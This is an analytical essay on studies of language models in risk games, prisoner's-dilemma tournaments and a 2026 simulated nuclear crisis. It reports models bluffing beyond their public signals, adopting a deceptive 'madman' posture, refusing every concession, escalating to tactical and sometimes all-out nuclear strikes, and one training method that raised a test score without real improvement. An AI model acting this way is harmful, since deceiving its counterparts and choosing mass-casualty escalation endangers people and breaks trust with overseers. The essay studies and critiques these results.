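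The same gap is easier to see in a game with an exact answer. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average prize is infinite (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 without end), yet people will pay only a few dollars to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, put the game to 28 models at two settings for randomness. Most bid modestly, with medians of $10 and $20. Huang and colleagues then capped the game at 20 tosses, which reduces the average prize to $21. A cautious person should bid the same or less, since the cap only removes a remote jackpot, but at least 25 of the 28 models bid exactly $21. Although the human standard comes from earlier research and not from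 giving people the same prompts, this looks much more like calculating the average prize than being cautious.

### Cooperation and retaliation

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) studied how models treat each other in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but in a repeated game the other player can retaliate.

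Whether cooperation scores higher than defection depends on how long the game is likely to last. If each round has a probability *p* of being the last, the game lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. Against an opponent who cooperates until first betrayed and then always defects, steady cooperation earns an average of 3/*p* points. Steady defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 4 + 1/*p*. Cooperation is therefore better when *p* is below one half. At 10 per cent it earns 30 points against 14 for defection, but at 75 per cent it earns 4 against 5.3.

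Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, most of them with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After every player had played every other, the researchers multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded the result. Two copies of a strategy that scored 25 per cent above average would become 2 × 1.25², or about three. Over five such phases, strategies spread or died out according to their scores. The models made 31,949 decisions in all and gave a written reason for each.

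When each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the newer Google and OpenAI models both cooperated more than 85 per cent of the time. When the chance was 75 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2 per cent of its moves and finished with 16 of the 24 places, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7 per cent and was extinct by the third phase. In another tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku went back to cooperating 63 per cent of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47 per cent for OpenAI's model and 9 per cent for Gemini. These were small models, now long out of date, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The difference at 75 per cent is too large to be explained by chance in individual moves, but it is weak evidence of how either company's current models would behave.

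Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' written reasoning helped produce their moves. In a coded sample, OpenAI's model retaliated against a defection 76 per cent of the time when its reasoning discussed the opponent's strategy, and never when it did not. Cases where a model acted on a mistake are stronger evidence. Gemini once calculated that a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round would last four rounds, when the true average is 1.33, and it cooperated, which would make sense in a longer game. OpenAI's model once misremembered a defection as cooperation and cooperated in return.

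These cases suggest that the reasoning mattered, but they don't prove it, because the history of the game could have shaped both the reason and the move. A direct test would alter the reasoning, for example by correcting Gemini's figure of four rounds to 1.33, and check whether the move changed. Ge and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence. They found that asking for an explanation changed the choices of many of their models. Other answers look more like excuses. OpenAI's model cooperated to "foster trust", even though its answer mentioned the 75 per cent chance that a game would end. Payne had earlier described human strategists who choose first and find the reasons afterwards.

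### Motives without feelings

None of this shows that a model feels anything, since a model can gamble when it is losing, or retaliate, without fear or anger. Payne's claim that machines lack felt, evolved motives therefore still stands. But in 2018 he inferred from it that machines would be free of the human tendency to fight harder for what they hold than for what they might gain, and that prediction fails. In his border-dispute scenario, models were more than twice as likely to send forces to recover territory as to gain it.

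These habits probably come from more than language. The companies train their models on much of the same text, including the same research on the prisoner's dilemma, yet the models played very differently. Some of the difference must come from later stages of training. One possible source is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters may well prefer an agreeable chatbot. A company could therefore make a model more forgiving in a crisis without considering crises during training.

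Payne and Alloui-Cros told every model to maximise its total score, but OpenAI's model kept cooperating even as that strategy wiped it out. They call it naive. Whether it was also misaligned depends on why it cooperated. If training had given it a generous disposition that outweighed the score, it was pursuing a different goal from the one it was given. If it was trying to maximise its score but reasoned badly about how to do so, it had the right goal. In its written reasons, the model usually defended cooperation as a way to earn more points, which supports the second explanation, but those reasons may not reveal what drove its choices.

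This makes it harder for a commander to specify goals than it was with the drones and the trucks, where the scores were written down and the commander could correct them. An officer who asks a language model for advice on a border crisis may describe the land as lost or as available without meaning to say anything about risk, and the choice of word may change the advice. The officer also cannot assume that a model that has seemed cautious will stay cautious, since it may bid like a cautious person in one version of a game and purely by calculation in the next.

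## The 2026 nuclear crisis simulation

Before 2026, Payne had asked models either for single decisions or for long series of simple ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had them manage an entire simulated nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

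### How the game works

One state, Alpha, has the better nuclear arsenal, and the other, Beta, has the larger army. Payne based them loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines ranging from 12 to 20 turns.

On each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts the opponent's next move. It then publicly signals what it intends to do and chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides move at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal until the following turn. A signal can therefore build or ruin a model's reputation, but it comes too late to warn the opponent of the move it describes.

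The models choose their actions from an escalation ladder, based on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's ranking of crisis moves from mild pressure to all-out nuclear war. Payne's version has 30 rungs. He gave each one a number, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125, and a first tactical strike on a military target is 450. The side that chooses the higher number on a turn gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a five-point lead in territory wins the game outright.

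Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chooses a move of 125 or above, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game replaces it with a move one to three rungs higher. The game reports the accident to that model but shows its opponent only the higher move. At 10 per cent a move, a player who makes 20 such moves has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

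### What the models did

The table leaves games between two copies of a model out of the wins, but includes them in the last two columns.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Games in which it reached 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

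GPT-5.2 changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it kept its moves low and lost all four games to the other models, but it won six of the eight games with one. The median of its highest move in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in wins, even with so few games, because if the six wins had been spread at random among the twelve games, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time.

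The simulation doesn't clearly show that the deadline itself made the difference, because the deadline scenarios were also more frightening. One includes a warning that whoever hesitates "faces total annihilation". Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the story. The best evidence that the time limit mattered comes from a scenario about mining rights, in which neither state's survival is at stake. GPT-5.2 still reached the level of tactical nuclear use in both of its games in this scenario, and won both. In one, it waited until the last turn, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a known final round makes aggression less risky, but real leaders still face the consequences after a deadline.

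Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

Two different results of the simulation are reported as 95 per cent. In 95 per cent of games, or 20 out of 21, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. King's College London used this figure in its headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). In 95 per cent of games, at least one side also reached 450, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The only exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond signalling.

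The figure for tactical use makes the models' behaviour sound more extreme than it typically was. Payne counts every move at 450 or above, which includes two threats of a strategic strike, at 850 and 950, as well as actual strikes. The figure is also the share of games with at least one such move, not the share of all moves. According to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose 450 or above in at most 11 per cent of its moves. An average game had about 31 moves. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching 450, 96 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9³¹). The real moves weren't independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly rare choice can occur in nearly every game.

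### Turn 19

The Regime Survival game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which had a deadline at turn 20, best shows the difference between what a model chose and what happened. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) and did so. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80). By turn 19 it was losing on territory, and it chose an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" (725), planning several low-yield strikes on troops, supply points and artillery inside the disputed territory, "strictly limited to military targets", to force a halt before the deadline. The accident rule then raised the move by three rungs to all-out nuclear war (1000), and the game ended.

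Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly state that GPT-5.2 chose 1000, both in this game and in a second game where it chose 950 and an accident added one rung. The main text is correct. The critique on LessWrong points out that the mistake affects one of Payne's arguments. He suggests that Claude learned its habit of stopping at 850, reasoning that both other models "proved willing to reach 1000", but only Gemini ever chose 1000.

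Payne presents turn 19 as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. The move was unexpected, since Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. But GPT-5.2 signaled 725 on that turn, the same move it chose. It had bluffed on turn 18 by doing less than it announced, and there is little sign that it planned the surprise.

The attack on the cities was an unintended outcome rather than an unintended goal, because the game changed GPT-5.2's move while the model's aim stayed the same. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, in a scenario that urged a first strike. The game carried out that choice exactly, so the problem lay in the choice itself. The two problems need different remedies. Training might make a model less willing to choose all-out war, but it can't prevent a garbled order or a launch fault, and even a perfectly reliable command system would have carried out Gemini's attack.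 GPT-5.2's choice wasn't harmless either, since it had decided to fire several nuclear weapons and left itself no margin for the kind of accident the game allowed.

After an accident, a model could tell its opponent that the move had been unintended. The prompts suggested considering this, but no model did it. Gemini instead planned to use the "madman" image that one accident had given it. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate, which Payne calls a classic error of attribution. That seems harsh, because a suspicious opponent would usually have been right. For example, 70 per cent of Claude's moves between 200 and 500 went further than it had signalled, far more than accidents could explain.

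### Restraint that gives way under pressure

GPT-5.2 showed restraint in open-ended games, and in one it described its aim as regaining territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Payne suspects that this priority came from RLHF, the training on human ratings. If raters reward answers that seem harmless, a model may come to value de-escalation for its own sake, even where escalating would win. He hypothesizes that RLHF sets a high threshold for escalation, which enough pressure can overcome, and that some restraint remains even then. This would explain why GPT-5.2 escalated when defeat was near but still tried to spare cities.

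Payne admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, because outsiders don't know how the company trained the model, and the underlying models may differ. Anthropic and Google also use RLHF, yet Claude and Gemini showed much less restraint, so RLHF alone can't explain the difference. A direct test would be to run the same model through the same crises before and after RLHF.

The hypothesis also assumes that GPT-5.2 departed from the goal it should have had. Payne writes that he assumed the players' ultimate goal was their state's security, perhaps with territory as a proxy, but that the code doesn't make this explicit. This is again a problem of goal specification. GPT-5.2 did badly in open-ended games when judged by territory, but its long stalemate against itself may have been the tournament's best result for security, because both states survived and neither used a nuclear weapon.

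*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a different way such training can fail. Training a model on cases that resembled a test of fictional dilemmas raised its test score but did not improve its results in separate audits. Some alignment training did carry over to very different situations. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in the same test fell to almost nothing.

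These findings concern Claude, not GPT-5.2, but they suggest a test of Payne's idea. If training sets a threshold, restraint should fail under high pressure. If training works only in situations like those it covered, restraint may fail in an unfamiliar setting even under little pressure.

Touchent's (2026) experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* points towards the second explanation. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the version, even when its side held 55 per cent of the resources to the opponent's 10 and was certain to win anyway. If only looming defeat could overcome GPT-5.2's restraint, it should have held back in that case. The wording of the prompt did favour launching, since it told the models to win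 and never mentioned civilians. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that GPT-5.2 has the settled reluctance to cross the final threshold that Payne's two accidents had seemed to suggest.

### The nuclear taboo

Since 1945 a taboo has held against any use of nuclear weapons, which makes first use what nuclear strategists call a firebreak. The models in Payne's simulation also had a firebreak, but it was higher on the escalation ladder, between tactical strikes and all-out war. In his essay about the results, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne reports "little sense of horror or revulsion" among the models at the prospect of nuclear war, although he had reminded them of the consequences.

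One of Payne's two explanations is that models have no fear. Fear shaped what Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962, and if the nuclear taboo rests partly on dread, a machine exposed to Hiroshima only through text may not fully acquire it. Payne had already worried in 2018 that removing emotion from strategy might be AI's greatest risk.

Touchent's experiment complicates that explanation because it produced more restraint without adding any fear. Given an English prompt and told to reason in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched against the nearly beaten opponent in 93 per cent of runs. When it was told to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37 per cent. In runs wholly in Japanese, the model often raised the moral consequences of a strike, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests that everyday Japanese vocabulary reflects the memory of the bombings, although nobody outside the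 companies can check the training data. If Touchent is right, models can learn part of the nuclear taboo from text, as they seem to have learned other human habits.

Payne's other explanation is that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 80 years, and perhaps no crisis has put leaders under enough pressure to break the taboo. Suppose, for illustration, that ten crises had tested it and that each carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear use. There would still be about an 11 per cent chance that all ten ended without nuclear use, so the historical record can't rule out a fragile taboo. The simulation can't show how strong the human taboo is either, because no people played the same game for comparison.

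### The game and the players

Some of what looks like the models' character may come from the simulation's rules. The side that escalates further gains territory, so a concession always loses more ground than standing still, and the rules don't reward peace. The scenarios also discourage concessions. In one, appearing weak will set off "a cascade of defections" among allies. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but these incentives make it less puzzling.

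Payne anticipated part of this objection in an appendix, where he asks whether the Cold War setting had primed the models. He answers that the models' own tendencies must matter, because identical rules and briefings produced very different behaviour. This is a good argument that the differences between the models came from the models themselves, but it doesn't show that the behaviour they shared, such as their refusal to concede, did too. A rule that pushed every player towards escalation would leave the differences between them intact.

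Gemini adopted a "madman" strategy, describing itself as projecting "unpredictable bravado" while calculating coolly underneath. Payne's briefing had already described Beta's leader as unpredictable, calculating and given to bravado, so Gemini was partly repeating what it had been told. But GPT-5.2 never presented unpredictability as a strategy, so the briefing was not enough by itself to produce this behavior.

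Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article for War on the Rocks, object to treating such experiments as wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that a game between models produces data only about models. They think the models escalate because of their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been written about accepting defeat. They also suggest that RLHF may explain the escalation and credit the idea to Payne, though he hypothesises that RLHF explains restraint.

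Payne agrees that he is studying machine psychology, but he also claims that the results support the theories of Kahn and of Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the strategic value of commitment. Panda and Reddie's point about training texts undermines that claim. If a model trained on Schelling's work reasons like him, that is weak evidence that he was right about people. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, proposes using open-ended wargames for the more modest purpose of stress-testing models that might influence decisions. Payne's simulation is more convincing as a stress test of this kind.

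In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Leo Keay argues that abstract games give limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. These results are closer to Payne's than they may seem, because Payne's models also used tactical weapons far more often than they chose all-out war. Keay also made his model explicitly weigh escalation against restraint, which may have encouraged restraint.

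### Newer models and human leaders

Payne published his code, but nobody appears to have repeated his game with newer models. In the nearest large study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and some newer ones, separate questions about 76 escalation scenarios, with five possible responses. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised GPT-5.2's combined rate of threats and use by about four percentage points, a much smaller shift than in Payne's deadline games.

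These questions had no opponent, no territory to win and no later turns, so they neither confirm nor refute Payne's results. They suggest that the structure of his game accounts for much of the nuclear use. They also show a weakness in any small tournament, since a model's choices can vary when the same situation is repeated. When the researchers put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Payne played most pairings of two models in a given scenario only once.

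Much of the danger doesn't depend on a model's goals. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, burying leaders in information and speeding up escalation. The models in Payne's simulation took the place of leaders, but he told Axios that he expects models to act as advisers (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*). Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises cover the final decision, but a model could still write the assessment that a president reads before making it.
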